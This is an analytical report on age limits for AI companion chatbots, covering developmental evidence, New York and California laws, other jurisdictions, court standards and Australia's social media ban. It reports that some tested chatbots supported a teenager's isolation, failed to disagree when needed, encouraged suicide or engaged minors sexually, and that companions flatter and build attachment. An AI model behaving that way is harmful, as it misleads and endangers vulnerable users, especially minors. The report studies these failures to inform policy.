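Clark tested only ten chatbots and was looking for failures, so the results don't show how common such answers are or how often an ordinary teenager would meet one. Companies also change their products often. Still, several leading products failed to disagree when a vulnerable user needed them to. More chatbots supported isolation than any of the other ideas, which is worrying because a chatbot that responds to keywords about suicide or sex might not flag isolation as dangerous.

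Neither test, as described, compared the teenager with an adult. Sending the same messages from a profile aged 15 and another aged 35 would show whether the chatbots treat younger users differently, but not which user is more likely to act on the answer. One relevant finding, among teenagers only, comes from Common Sense Media's survey, in which 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than 15- to 17-year-olds to trust a companion's advice.

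An age limit on sexual content doesn't depend on showing that teenagers react more strongly than adults. Societies already hold that a 13-year-old can't choose sexual role-play with a chatbot in the way an adult can, and a company that offers it to her is at fault even if she seems unharmed. This is the clearest case for treating users differently by age, but while it supports removing sexual content from minors' accounts, it doesn't necessarily support closing them.

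### A medical framework with five risks

In *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a May 2026 *JAMA Pediatrics* Viewpoint, Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker describe five kinds of risk to children under 13 and adolescents aged 13 to 17: data harvesting, overtrust, sexual interactions, attachment and dependence. They propose a remedy for each.

Their main worry about data is advertising. A trusted AI girlfriend could learn when a boy is most likely to give in to pressure to buy something, so they want limits on data collection and targeting. Their evidence on overtrust comes mostly from younger children. In a study of 6- to 10-year-olds, 65% thought an AI assistant could be a friend and 41% thought they could trust it with a secret. They propose thorough safety testing and designs that make users think for themselves.

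They want products that minors use to allow no sexual interactions. They compare sexual approaches by a chatbot with online grooming, which is associated with shame, depression and suicidal thoughts, but the research they cite is about grooming by people.

They argue that attachment becomes a risk because companies can exploit it. A company could let a child grow fond of a character and then charge for access to it. They would allow a chatbot to be warm where warmth serves a purpose, such as tutoring, but not to build attachment for its own sake. They would also limit features such as notifications and leaderboards to prevent dependence. They say teenagers have weaker impulse control than adults, which fits the research on self-control, but their evidence that lonely people depend more on ChatGPT comes from adults.

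Most of the framework concerns how vulnerable teenagers are now. Two parts also rely on the claim about later development: that sexual role-play can distort what teenagers learn about relationships, and that time with a chatbot reduces their practice in dealing with people. Even if both were false, each of the five remedies would still have some support.

Radesky and colleagues do not propose a legal minimum age. They place most of the responsibility on companies and policymakers, and suggest that families use parental controls to keep young people from installing these apps. Common Sense Media, looking at many of the same dangers, recommends that nobody under 18 use companions. The disagreement is partly about whether companies will fix their products. The Viewpoint's remedies are less restrictive if a company can make a companion safe for a 15-year-old, but if it can't or won't, keeping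 the 15-year-old out is safer in the meantime.

### Each ground points to a different age

The grounds for treating young users differently do not all lead to 18, or to a ban.

| Ground | Ages at which the concern is greatest | Remedy that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the chatbot too much | Under about 11, and 13–14 more than 15–17 | Reminders that it is a machine; testing for bad advice |
| Not understanding data terms | Under about 16 | Parental consent; limits on keeping and selling data |
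| Weak self-control under emotion or pressure | Through the teens and past 18 | Limits on notifications and other features that prolong use |
| Onset of eating disorders | 14–17 | Safeguards against advice on dieting |
| Onset of psychotic and mood disorders | 18–24 more than 14–17 | Detecting delusions and crises, at any age |
| Sexual content | Under the legal age for such content | Removing it from minors' accounts |
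| Encouragement of suicide | Any age | Fixing the product for everyone |

A legislator could combine these grounds and argue that nearly all of them apply to a 14-year-old but only a few to a 25-year-old. That is a fair argument for stronger protection at 14, and it doesn't depend on any one study. It is less persuasive at 17, because by then cognitive capacity has nearly levelled off, trust in companions' advice is lower than at 13, and some of the remaining risks are at least as high at 19.

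### Gradual change and fixed birthdays

Critics of age limits object that none of these traits changes on a birthday and that people of the same age differ widely, and the evidence supports both points. In the multinational study, the age trend accounted for only 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity. Some of the remaining variation must be measurement error, since a few short tasks can't measure self-control precisely, but much of it probably reflects real differences between people of the same age.

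Executive function also varies a great deal. Between 10 and 15, accuracy in the American datasets rose by about 0.14 standard deviations a year, or 0.7 in total. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen 10-year-old would outscore a randomly chosen 15-year-old about 30% of the time. The change after 15 is smaller. If the gap between 15 and 19 were 0.2 standard deviations, the 15-year-old would score higher 44% of the time.

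Physical maturity is no better as a guide. According to *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence*, adolescents with more mature bones have better working memory and process information faster than others their age. But *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index*, which followed 141 children from the age of 11, found that boys in advanced puberty had weaker impulse control and took more risks than their peers. A 14-year-old boy who looks 17 might therefore think faster than his classmates but also take more risks.

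The usual reply is that the law needs rules people can apply. A company could test every new user's self-control, but the test would be unreliable, an older sister could take it for her brother, and the company would end up holding even more sensitive information about children. Using a date of birth is simpler and treats everyone alike. American law already accepts rough age limits, letting people drive before they can vote and vote before they can buy alcohol. Icenogle and colleagues similarly write that developmental science should "inform, but not dictate" where age limits are set.

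This reply justifies an age limit that fits some people badly, but it doesn't help to choose between 16, 18 and 21, or require the same limit for everything. A law could allow sexual content only from 18, require parental consent to data collection until 16, and require a safe response to a suicidal user of any age. How much imprecision is acceptable also depends on what people lose by being on the wrong side of the limit. A sociable 17-year-old who has to wait a year for a companion app loses little, but an isolated 14-year-old might lose much more.

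## What age limits exist for AI companions, and what evidence do they cite?

Most lawmakers who restrict AI companions set the age limit at 18, but their restrictions differ. Some ban minors from using the product. Others allow minors to use it but require the company to switch off certain behaviour, such as professing love. Others require the company to identify and reduce the risks to children.

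If a 15-year-old wants to tell a chatbot that she has fallen out with her best friend, an access ban stops her from opening the app. A features ban lets the chatbot help her plan an apology but doesn't let it say that it is her friend. Under a duty to assess risk, what she can do with the chatbot depends on what the company decided was dangerous.

### New York bars twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a company may offer minors any chatbot that has none of the twelve features. Some early coverage made the law sound like a ban on companions, including LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, which summarised it as "banning companion chatbots for children that engage on 12 prohibited categories".

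| Kind of feature | What a chatbot may not do with a user under 18 |
|---|---|
| Simulated relationship (eight features) | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions; imply a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user; offer personal opinions or emotional appeals; flatter; ask unprompted questions about feelings; use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago; deceive minors about being a machine; simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general identifies |
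| Dangerous influence (three features) | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails |
| Sexual content (one feature) | Produce or facilitate sexually explicit material |

The law applies to nearly any generative AI that holds a conversation, including ChatGPT. It exempts customer service, internal business tools, and research or technical assistants that can't discuss other topics. A general chatbot would have to change how it behaves with teenagers, but an app that sells virtual boyfriends would have almost nothing left to offer them, so the law comes close to an access ban for such apps.

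The rule on memory has no exception for safety. If a boy mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the chatbot could be barred from using that information on Tuesday. California's newer law also limits memory but includes a safety exception.

Legislators removed three provisions from the bill before passing it. The January version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I" or "me", allowed injured users to sue, and banned the promotion of serious physical harm to other people. Legislators also made the rule on flattery stricter, since the January version barred flattery only where it took priority over the user's safety.

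Companies may offer the barred features only after checking that a user is an adult. The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, but the law firm Fox Rothschild explains that the duty to check comes first, so not knowing a user's age is no defence. Companies can take a user's word only if the user says they are a minor. They must offer more than one method of checking, including one that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

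### The reasons New York's supporters gave

New York's law contains no findings about child development. The politicians behind it argued mostly from acute harm. Governor Hochul said there had been "too many tragic incidents" (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). Alex Bores, the sponsor in the state Assembly, wanted to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT for his suicide (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*).

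That reason fits the ban on promoting suicide better than the ban on flattery or personal opinions. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet for legislators, makes a fuller case for the relationship rules. It argues that chatbots simulate intimacy by mirroring emotions, validating the user and being constantly available, and that the resulting attachment can displace real relationships. This argument combines altered input with displacement. As evidence, the fact sheet cites the group's own survey of teenagers, its product tests and a list of individual cases, which includes seven lawsuits against OpenAI, most of them concerning adults.

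Brain development comes up only briefly. When the bill's Senate sponsor introduced it, the National Alliance on Mental Illness said adolescents were particularly vulnerable "given brain development and identity exploration". The statement, printed in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, cites no study. The analogy with social media had more practical influence. LaCasse reports that Hochul presented the law as building on the state's earlier law against addictive feeds, and the new law uses the same methods of checking age.

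Opponents questioned both the age and the wording. Sepe (2026), writing for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* that the rules should cover users under 13, "in accordance with established practices", so that teenagers keep their access to information. The age of 13 comes from federal rules on children's data, so it is also not based on evidence about companions. The Business Council (2026) complained that an earlier version covered tutoring tools, shopping assistants and coding software. The final law exempts some of these if they stick to their purpose, but keeps the broad definition.

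Justine Gluck of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum made a more neutral criticism. She says in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) that several categories are so broad that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot that tells a nervous 16-year-old her essay is very good might be flattering her or giving an honest assessment.

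New York already had a companion law that protects users of every age. WSHU (2025) reports that it requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer those users to a crisis centre, and remind all users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. The age limit therefore mainly adds restrictions on simulated relationships and sexual content.

### California chose duties over a ban

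California passed its own AI companion law, SB 243, in 2025. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators, describes its requirements. Companies must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, whatever the user's age. If they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to stop it from producing sexual images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

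A stricter bill that year, the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), would have banned offering children any companion that was "foreseeably capable" of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or violence. In the Assembly Democratic Caucus' *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, Bauer-Kahan's office cited links between companions and depression, isolation, disordered eating and suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban". His concern was reasonable, since it is hard to guarantee that a language model will never say something harmful.

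SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, took its place. Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must evaluate the harm a new or substantially modified chatbot could do to children before releasing it, and take reasonable measures to reduce the risks. The company must have an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that, although companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

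California also requires companies that admit minors to take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour. These include claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Some of California's rules are looser than New York's. They restrict only praise that is "disproportionate to the context" and don't forbid personal opinions.

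California also sets limits that only a parent can change:

- no use of earlier conversations to shape new ones, with some leeway for users aged 16 and 17
- no push notifications
- one hour in a single session
- two hours a day in total.

Unlike New York's law, the time limits directly address displacement. However, according to the committee's analysis, ChatGPT and Gemini can count as companion chatbots, so a teenager could use up the two hours on homework. Parents can relax the limits or block a child under 16 altogether, but a teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's cannot change them.

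Companies can even avoid separating users by age. Instead of determining who is a minor, they may give the children's protections to everyone.

### What California's lawmakers knew about development

The only legislative findings in SB 1119 explain why audit reports should be confidential. An earlier version would have made companies assess "differential risks across age groups and developmental stages", which researchers have not yet measured, but the final text omits this requirement.

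Legislators did receive some arguments about development. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), quotes the bill's author, Steve Padilla, as saying that companions hold young people's attention "at the expense of their real-world relationships". The analysis also states that the full effects of turning to AI instead of people are unknown, especially for children.

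The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a paper suggesting that companions may give unrealistic expectations to younger users who are "still developing relational capacities", and a report in which Minnesota's attorney general warns of "social deskilling". Both describe possible risks, and the attorney general's warning also covers vulnerable adults. Most of the analysis concerns acute harm, and its list of deaths and violence linked to chatbots includes people aged 20 and 23.

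*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, another of the chatbot law's authors, justifies it by pointing to a youth mental health crisis. It also reports that Newsom signed a law the same day that bars addictive social media features for users under 16. California set the threshold at 16 for these features and 18 for chatbots, and the chatbot law includes no explanation for the difference.

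OpenAI supported SB 1119. OpenAI and Common Sense Media had earlier proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children, but put it on hold after child safety groups and others objected to its contents and the process. Industry associations opposed SB 1119 as too prescriptive, while some children's advocates wanted it to be closer to New York's.

### Congress and other countries

The main federal proposal for an access ban is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would prohibit companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18 and require them to verify users' ages. Its findings refer to the developmental vulnerabilities of minors and to grooming, addiction and self-harm. A rival bill, the CHAT Act, would let minors use companions with a parent's consent. In October 2026 Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.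 Bills that don't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum age for companions, but it prohibits AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or hardship in a way that distorts people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent. The Parliament treated companions largely as an extension of social media by giving all three the same age limit.

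Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require providers to prevent companion chatbots from having sexual conversations with under-18s or encouraging them to harm themselves. Providers must also check users' ages where the risk requires it. The justification for these codes is acute harm. Australia's better-known minimum age of 16 applies to social media accounts.

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, sets no age limit specifically for AI companions, though it requires services within its scope to protect children from pornography and content that encourages suicide. Some chatbots fall outside the Act because it mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with each other. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed requiring a guardian's consent before a minor uses AI for emotional companionship.

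### Company limits

Character.AI made the most drastic change. In October 2025, after several families had sued, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, although they could still make videos and stories with its characters. The company said that regulators had asked how such chat might affect teenagers even when content filters worked perfectly. This is a reason for caution about the chat itself, but it isn't a claim that adolescence is a sensitive period.

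Other companies continued to allow teenagers but changed their products. The Assembly committee's analysis reports that Meta introduced daily time limits, restrictions on which AI characters teenagers can use, and summaries of their chats for parents. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to a teenager's, switch off memory, and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. xAI added a children's mode with a PIN.

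In January 2026 OpenAI also began using age prediction in ChatGPT. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as what time of day they are active and how old the account is. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the teenage settings, which an adult can remove by verifying their age. Most adults therefore do not have to show identification, but OpenAI has to analyse how everyone uses ChatGPT.

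Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, which set no age limit for chatbots, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. In an earlier letter, 42 attorneys general asked AI companies to tailor conversations to users' ages, so that young children don't receive the same violent and sexual content as adults.

| Rule or proposal | Age | What it restricts | Main reason given |
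|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | All ages | Requires suicide protocols and reminders | Acute harm; design that keeps people engaged |
| New York, 2026 | Under 18 | Twelve features | Acute harm; attachment and displacement, from supporters |
| California AB 1064, vetoed | Under 18 | Access to companions capable of specified harms | Depression, isolation, self-harm |
| California SB 1119, 2026 | Under 18, with a parental block under 16 | Behaviour, memory and time; requires risk assessment | Acute harm; displacement; youth mental health |
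| GUARD Act, proposed | Under 18 | Access to AI companions | Developmental vulnerability; acute harm |
| European Parliament, non-binding | Under 16, or 13 with consent | Access | Analogy with social media |
| Australian codes, 2026 | Under 18 | Sexual and self-harm content | Acute harm |
| Character.AI, 2025 | Under 18 | Open-ended chat | Unknown effects on teenagers; lawsuits |

### What professional bodies recommend

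Common Sense Media, which is not a professional body, takes the firmest position. In a statement on California's vetoed bill, it said the research was "clear" that companions are not safe for anyone under 18. Its tests are good evidence of faults in the products tested, but they don't show whether a better-designed companion would be harmful at 17 and safe at 18.

*The Child Development Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Society for Research in Child Development, is more cautious about the evidence and says that research on children still lags behind the products. It recommends keeping AI "task-bound" for children, so that a chatbot might help with fractions but would avoid open-ended, friend-like conversation and would direct a child who raised an emotional problem to a trusted adult. The society also wants schools to teach children how AI affects trust and relationships.

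The brief supports these recommendations with findings that adolescents may feel closer to companion-like chatbots, especially if they are socially or emotionally vulnerable, and that some therapy and companion bots respond badly in a crisis. Its evidence that AI reduces mental effort comes from adults and college students. The brief doesn't mention sensitive periods or propose a minimum age. It asks Congress to fund research on "how, when, and with whom" AI affects development. Choosing an age limit on developmental grounds would require knowing when those effects occur.

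The American Psychological Association's June 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescent well-being also does not call for a ban. It asks companies to design AI differently for adolescents than for adults and to set boundaries on simulated relationships. One reason it gives is that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a bot's accuracy and intentions. That risk would differ by age even if bots caused no lasting change in development. The advisory also argues that society should not repeat the mistakes it made with social media.

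### How much proof American courts require

A state legislature can pass an age limit on weak evidence, but the state may have to defend the limit in court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects minors' right to receive speech as well as companies' right to produce it. The evidence a state needs depends largely on the kind of speech it restricts.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a restriction is necessary to serve a compelling interest, and it wanted evidence that the games directly caused harm to minors. California offered psychological studies, but the Court said that nearly all of them showed only correlation, and that the effects were small and no different from those of other media, such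 as cartoons. It also found it odd that the state considered the games so dangerous but let children play them if a parent bought them.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) set an easier standard for sexual material that is harmful to minors. The Court upheld a Texas law requiring websites to verify visitors' ages if such material makes up more than a third of their content. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law advances an important interest without burdening much more speech than it needs to. Minors have no constitutional right to this material, and the Court considered the burden on adults incidental. It did not require studies proving that the material harms children.

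A ban on sexual role-play with minors is therefore easier to defend in court than a ban on flattery or expressions of friendship. If a court treated a chatbot's friendly words as protected speech, it could ask New York for the kind of causal evidence that California lacked in *Brown*. Surveys showing that lonely teenagers use chatbots more would not be enough. A time limit might face an easier legal test than a rule about what a chatbot says, because the limit applies regardless of topic.

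Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech at all is unsettled. The Assembly committee's staff think a state can restrict AI that is "operating on its own". They rely partly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the more a decision is left to an AI system, the weaker its connection to anyone's right to speak. But they also quote legal scholars who think that when people carefully shape a model to reflect their own views, its output may count as their speech. A company that writes a character's personality in detail could make that argument.

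The staff also say that the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI rejected the company's free speech defence. This slightly overstates the judge's preliminary ruling. The case settled, so no higher court reviewed the question.

The staff also defend SB 1119 by saying that it generally covers "abhorrent content" that would expose a human adult to liability for saying it to a child. That is true of encouraging suicide or soliciting sex, but the final law also restricts excessive praise, which an adult can legally give a child.

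The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed both the New York and California bills, was one of the two groups that challenged state social media laws in *Moody*. If a court found part of either chatbot law unconstitutional, the rest could survive, because both laws say that their provisions are severable. For example, New York could lose its rule on flattery but keep its ban on encouraging self-harm.

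## Does the argument from sensitive periods to an age limit hold?

Supporters of age limits on AI companions often mention sensitive periods, but they rarely spell out how one would justify a limit. A complete argument needs five premises:

1. A particular social ability has a sensitive period that covers the ages the law restricts.
2. AI companions change the experience this ability depends on by enough to matter.
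3. The resulting harm lasts, and it is worse at those ages than in adulthood.
4. The legal age matches the end of the sensitive period.
5. The limit restores the missing experience at an acceptable cost.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 17%. An age limit could still be a good idea for other reasons, such as teenagers' weaker self-control, but its supporters should argue from those reasons instead.

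### From a developing brain to a "sensitive window"

Writers often treat the fact that the adolescent brain is still changing as proof of a sensitive period. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) writes under the heading "The Adolescent Brain as a Sensitive Window" that the brain "undergoes substantial maturation" and that reward systems mature before impulse-control systems. Gill, in *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, warns of "the displacement of human relationships during sensitive growth phases" but doesn't specify which phases or what develops during them.

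Neither text names an ability that has a sensitive period, compares the same experience in a teenager and an adult, or cites a lasting effect of AI. Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that research on long-term effects still lags behind the products. She defines adolescence as ages 13 to 18 because most platforms allow independent use from 13 and special legal protections last until 18. These boundaries suit a policy report, but they come from terms of service and statutes, so they aren't evidence of when a sensitive period begins or ends.

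She does offer a mechanism that researchers could test. When a teenager tells a joke and a friend reacts worse than he expected, the mismatch prompts him to revise his assumptions. A chatbot that always agrees would give him fewer such corrections. This is a specific version of the worry about altered input. But adults also learn from unexpected reactions. Neugnot-Cerioli cites evidence that the weight people give to feedback changes during adolescence. That evidence doesn't show that the weight peaks then, or that someone who misses a lesson at 15 can't learn it at 25.

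The human sensitive periods with the firmest evidence come much earlier. Visual deprivation does the most damage in the first year, infants lose sensitivity to foreign speech sounds before their first birthday, and the Bucharest team's estimates, though shaky, all fall between 12 and 24 months. Some periods last longer, with parts of vision remaining vulnerable until 8 or 9 and one disputed estimate for grammar of 17.4 years. But the new limits mostly affect teenagers, and the evidence for a social sensitive period at that age consists mainly of rodent experiments and teenagers' stronger short-term reactions to peers. Toddlers are more likely to encounter AI in a toy, and an age check does little when a parent buys and sets up the toy.

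### Orphanages, languages, social media and a chimpanzee

Because there is so little direct evidence, people on all sides argue from analogies. Grindal's opinion article for the World Economic Forum, *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, describes an experiment from the early 1930s. Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their son Donald, who was 10 months old when she arrived. They gave the two the same comforts, schedule and expectations. Gua began to walk more upright and to understand some language. The Kelloggs stopped after nine months, which Grindal says was because Donald was behaving like a chimpanzee. He thinks AI companions for toddlers could be a similar experiment on a much larger scale.

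| Case | What changed | Severity | Dose | Age | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian orphanages | Responsive care was missing | Extreme | Nearly all day, for months or years | Birth to about 3½ | Partial; some problems lasted into adulthood |
| Second language learned late | Exposure to the new language began late | Mild, since learners already have a first language | Years of exposure | Childhood to adulthood | Adults keep learning, more slowly |
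| Social media | Contact with people moved online | Mild for most users | Up to several hours a day | Best measured from 10 to 20 | Small dips in satisfaction a year later at some ages |
| Donald and Gua | A chimpanzee joined the family | Unclear; his parents were still there | Most of the day, for nine months | 10 to 19 months | One child, so little can be inferred |
| AI companions | A simulated partner joins or replaces people | Mild for most, greater for heavy users | From a few minutes to hours a day | Mostly 13 and over | Unknown |

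Companions that displaced time with people would, like the orphanages, reduce a child's contact with responsive people, but by far less. The British adoptees who had spent less than six months in an institution had few lasting problems. In six months, a child awake for 12 hours a day spends about 2,160 waking hours there. A teenager who talks to a companion for an hour a day would take almost six years to reach that total, even if every hour replaced an hour with people.

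Language learning is a useful analogy because it suggests that a human sensitive period could last into the late teens. If social skills worked like grammar, the harm would also be milder, because a teenager who missed some practice could still learn later, though more slowly.

Donald's case is the closest match for altered input, because his parents stayed and the unusual companion was an addition. But he was one baby, with no comparison child, and his playmate could chase him around the house, whereas toddlers in laboratory experiments learned little from characters on screens. The Kelloggs' experiment also included no older child or adult, so it can't show that Donald was more impressionable than a 15-year-old would have been. Grindal uses the story only to argue about young children. He writes that "the younger a child, the greater the risk", and notes that most teenagers treat companions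 as tools and prefer their real friends. If he is right, the story gives reason to worry about toys for three-year-olds but only weakly supports an age limit of 18.

Social media is the closest match to AI companions in age, dose and severity, and researchers have found the smallest effects there. However, teenagers on social media are at least talking to people.

### Enough exposure, lasting harm, and the right birthday

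AI companions probably don't change the typical teenage user's social experience much, since most teenage users still spend more time with friends than with companions. The second premise is much more plausible for the minority who use companions for hours every night. A supporter of an age limit could reasonably say that the law should protect that minority. But a daily time limit would restrict their use without affecting a teenager who tries an app twice and gets bored.

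The third premise is untested, because researchers haven't compared the lasting effects of AI companions on teenagers with those on adults. The evidence that chatbots make people lonelier comes mostly from adults, whom the limit doesn't cover.

A legal age limit doesn't have to match a biological boundary to the month, but it should be near one. A limit based on the earlier windows in the British social media data might end at 14 for girls and 16 for boys, and one based on the last window would have to include 19-year-olds. Gill also thinks vulnerability rises in early adulthood, when people leave school and home. Eighteen has practical advantages, mainly that other laws already use it, but no study of social development singles it out.

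### The myth of the first three years

Policymakers have argued from sensitive periods before. In the 1990s, American foundations, journalists and politicians said new brain science had shown that the first three years of life were decisive. *Newsweek* put the idea on its cover, and the White House held a conference on it in April 1997. Proponents reasoned that connections between neurons multiply until about age three, so those years must be the critical period, when an enriched environment does permanent good. Colorado's governor told a newspaper that early education could raise adult intelligence by a third.

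John Bruer criticized this reasoning in *Time for Some Critical Thinking* (1998). Monkeys raised in darkness form connections in the same pattern as other monkeys, so the burst of growth isn't a response to stimulation, and there was little reason to think that singing to babies would add to it. Skills also keep improving after the number of connections starts to fall. Bruer accepted that critical periods exist, but found firm evidence for them only in components of the senses and movement, and in parts of language such as grammar. These systems need experiences so common that almost every child gets them at home. The research was therefore no help in choosing a nursery or toy, though it did give doctors a good reason to treat cataracts and misaligned eyes early.

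Advocates for the early years pointed to the part of the curve where brain connections multiply. The current argument about adolescence uses the later part, where the brain prunes them. If both growth and decline indicate a sensitive period, most of childhood is one, and a legislator can't use the curve to choose an age. Bruer's *A Bridge Too Far*, a later restatement of his case against basing education on neuroscience, describes an earlier use of the pruning argument, by advocates who wanted more stimulating classrooms in case adolescent pruning left pupils unable to learn new skills.

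The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that Sharon Landesman Ramey, an author on child development, thought Bruer had exaggerated the claims of researchers and advocates to create a sensation. But in a spiked interview, *Early childhood maketh not the man* (2014), Bruer recalled that several scientists had agreed with him that policy documents went beyond the evidence. One was Charles Nelson, a leader of the Bucharest experiment. Bruer believed his book had made advocates more careful.

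The claims grew in England anyway. Lowe, Lee and Macvarish (2015), in *Biologising parenting*, analysed 42 policy and advocacy documents from 1998 to 2012. A 2003 government paper on children didn't mention brain development, but less than a decade later many documents treated it as determining a child's future. One health paper stated that a three-year-old has "around twice the number of neurons of an adult", which seems to confuse neurons with the connections between them. Another justified help for disadvantaged families by describing what happens in the brain when a child is spoken to, loved and allowed to move about. Lowe and colleagues point out that children who lack all of this are much more like those in the Romanian orphanages than those in ordinary poor families.

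Nurseries and parenting programmes may still have been good ideas, but a mistaken reason for them can direct help to the wrong people. Some experts explained the fading benefits of Head Start, the American preschool programme, by saying that it began at three, too late to rewire the brain. Anyone who believed that would have given up on four-year-olds. Similarly, a legislator who believes that social development is complete at 18 might ignore how AI companions affect 19-year-olds.

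The worry about AI companions is stronger than the early-years argument in one respect, because critics fear that children will lose normal experiences. Early-years campaigners hoped that extra stimulation would improve on normal development, which research on sensitive periods had never shown. Bruer could reassure parents because children almost always get the experiences they need. A machine that replaced enough human company would weaken that reassurance, especially for babies.

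### What happened when Australia set a limit

Even if every claim about development were true, an age limit would help only if it changed what teenagers did. The best evidence on whether limits do this comes from Australia, which has required social media platforms since 10 December 2025 to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts.

The Australian regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again three months later. These results are from the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026):

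| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Uses messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Agrees that "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent unaware of the child's social media use, among children who used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

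Few children had needed much ingenuity to keep their accounts. Of those who still had accounts, half said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over. Only 7% had used a virtual private network (VPN), which can hide a user's location. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities. The survey had no comparison group, so some of the reported changes may be due to the time of year or to the children getting older.

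Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing adolescents just under 16 with those just over it, who should otherwise be very similar. They found no clear difference in daily use at the threshold. But only 87 people were close enough to 16 for that analysis. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 92-point fall to an 83-point rise, so the result is consistent with both no effect and a large reduction in use. The study had been designed to detect a gap of 45 percentage points.

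The simpler figures from the same study are a little more encouraging. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. Taken at face value, the younger group ended up about 17 points lower than if it had followed the older group's trend. But the groups were small, and a 15-year-old may be reluctant to admit using something the law has just restricted.

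Australia's social media ban for under-16s hasn't obviously become more effective with time. In a survey in July 2026, seven months after the ban took effect, 105 of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 had kept or created at least one account. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in 2024, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026).

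The government defends the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is partly fair, because a limit that some teenagers evade can still reduce harm. Reuters' *Australia Toughens Kids' Social Media Ban, Doubles Potential Penalties for Tech Firms* (2026) reports that Australia also plans to double the maximum penalties and give the regulator more power to demand evidence from companies. Stricter enforcement could work. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that visits to pornography sites in Britain fell by 30–50% after age checks began, although VPN subscriptions also rose sharply.

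The law may also do more for children who haven't started using social media. Barnes and colleagues expect the largest benefit among those now under eight. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports research that supports delay. In a survey described in Science Media Centre Spain's *Most young Australians intended to continue using social media*, anxiety and depression were associated with a younger age at first use. But children who started younger have usually used social media for longer, and parents who allow early use may differ from other parents.

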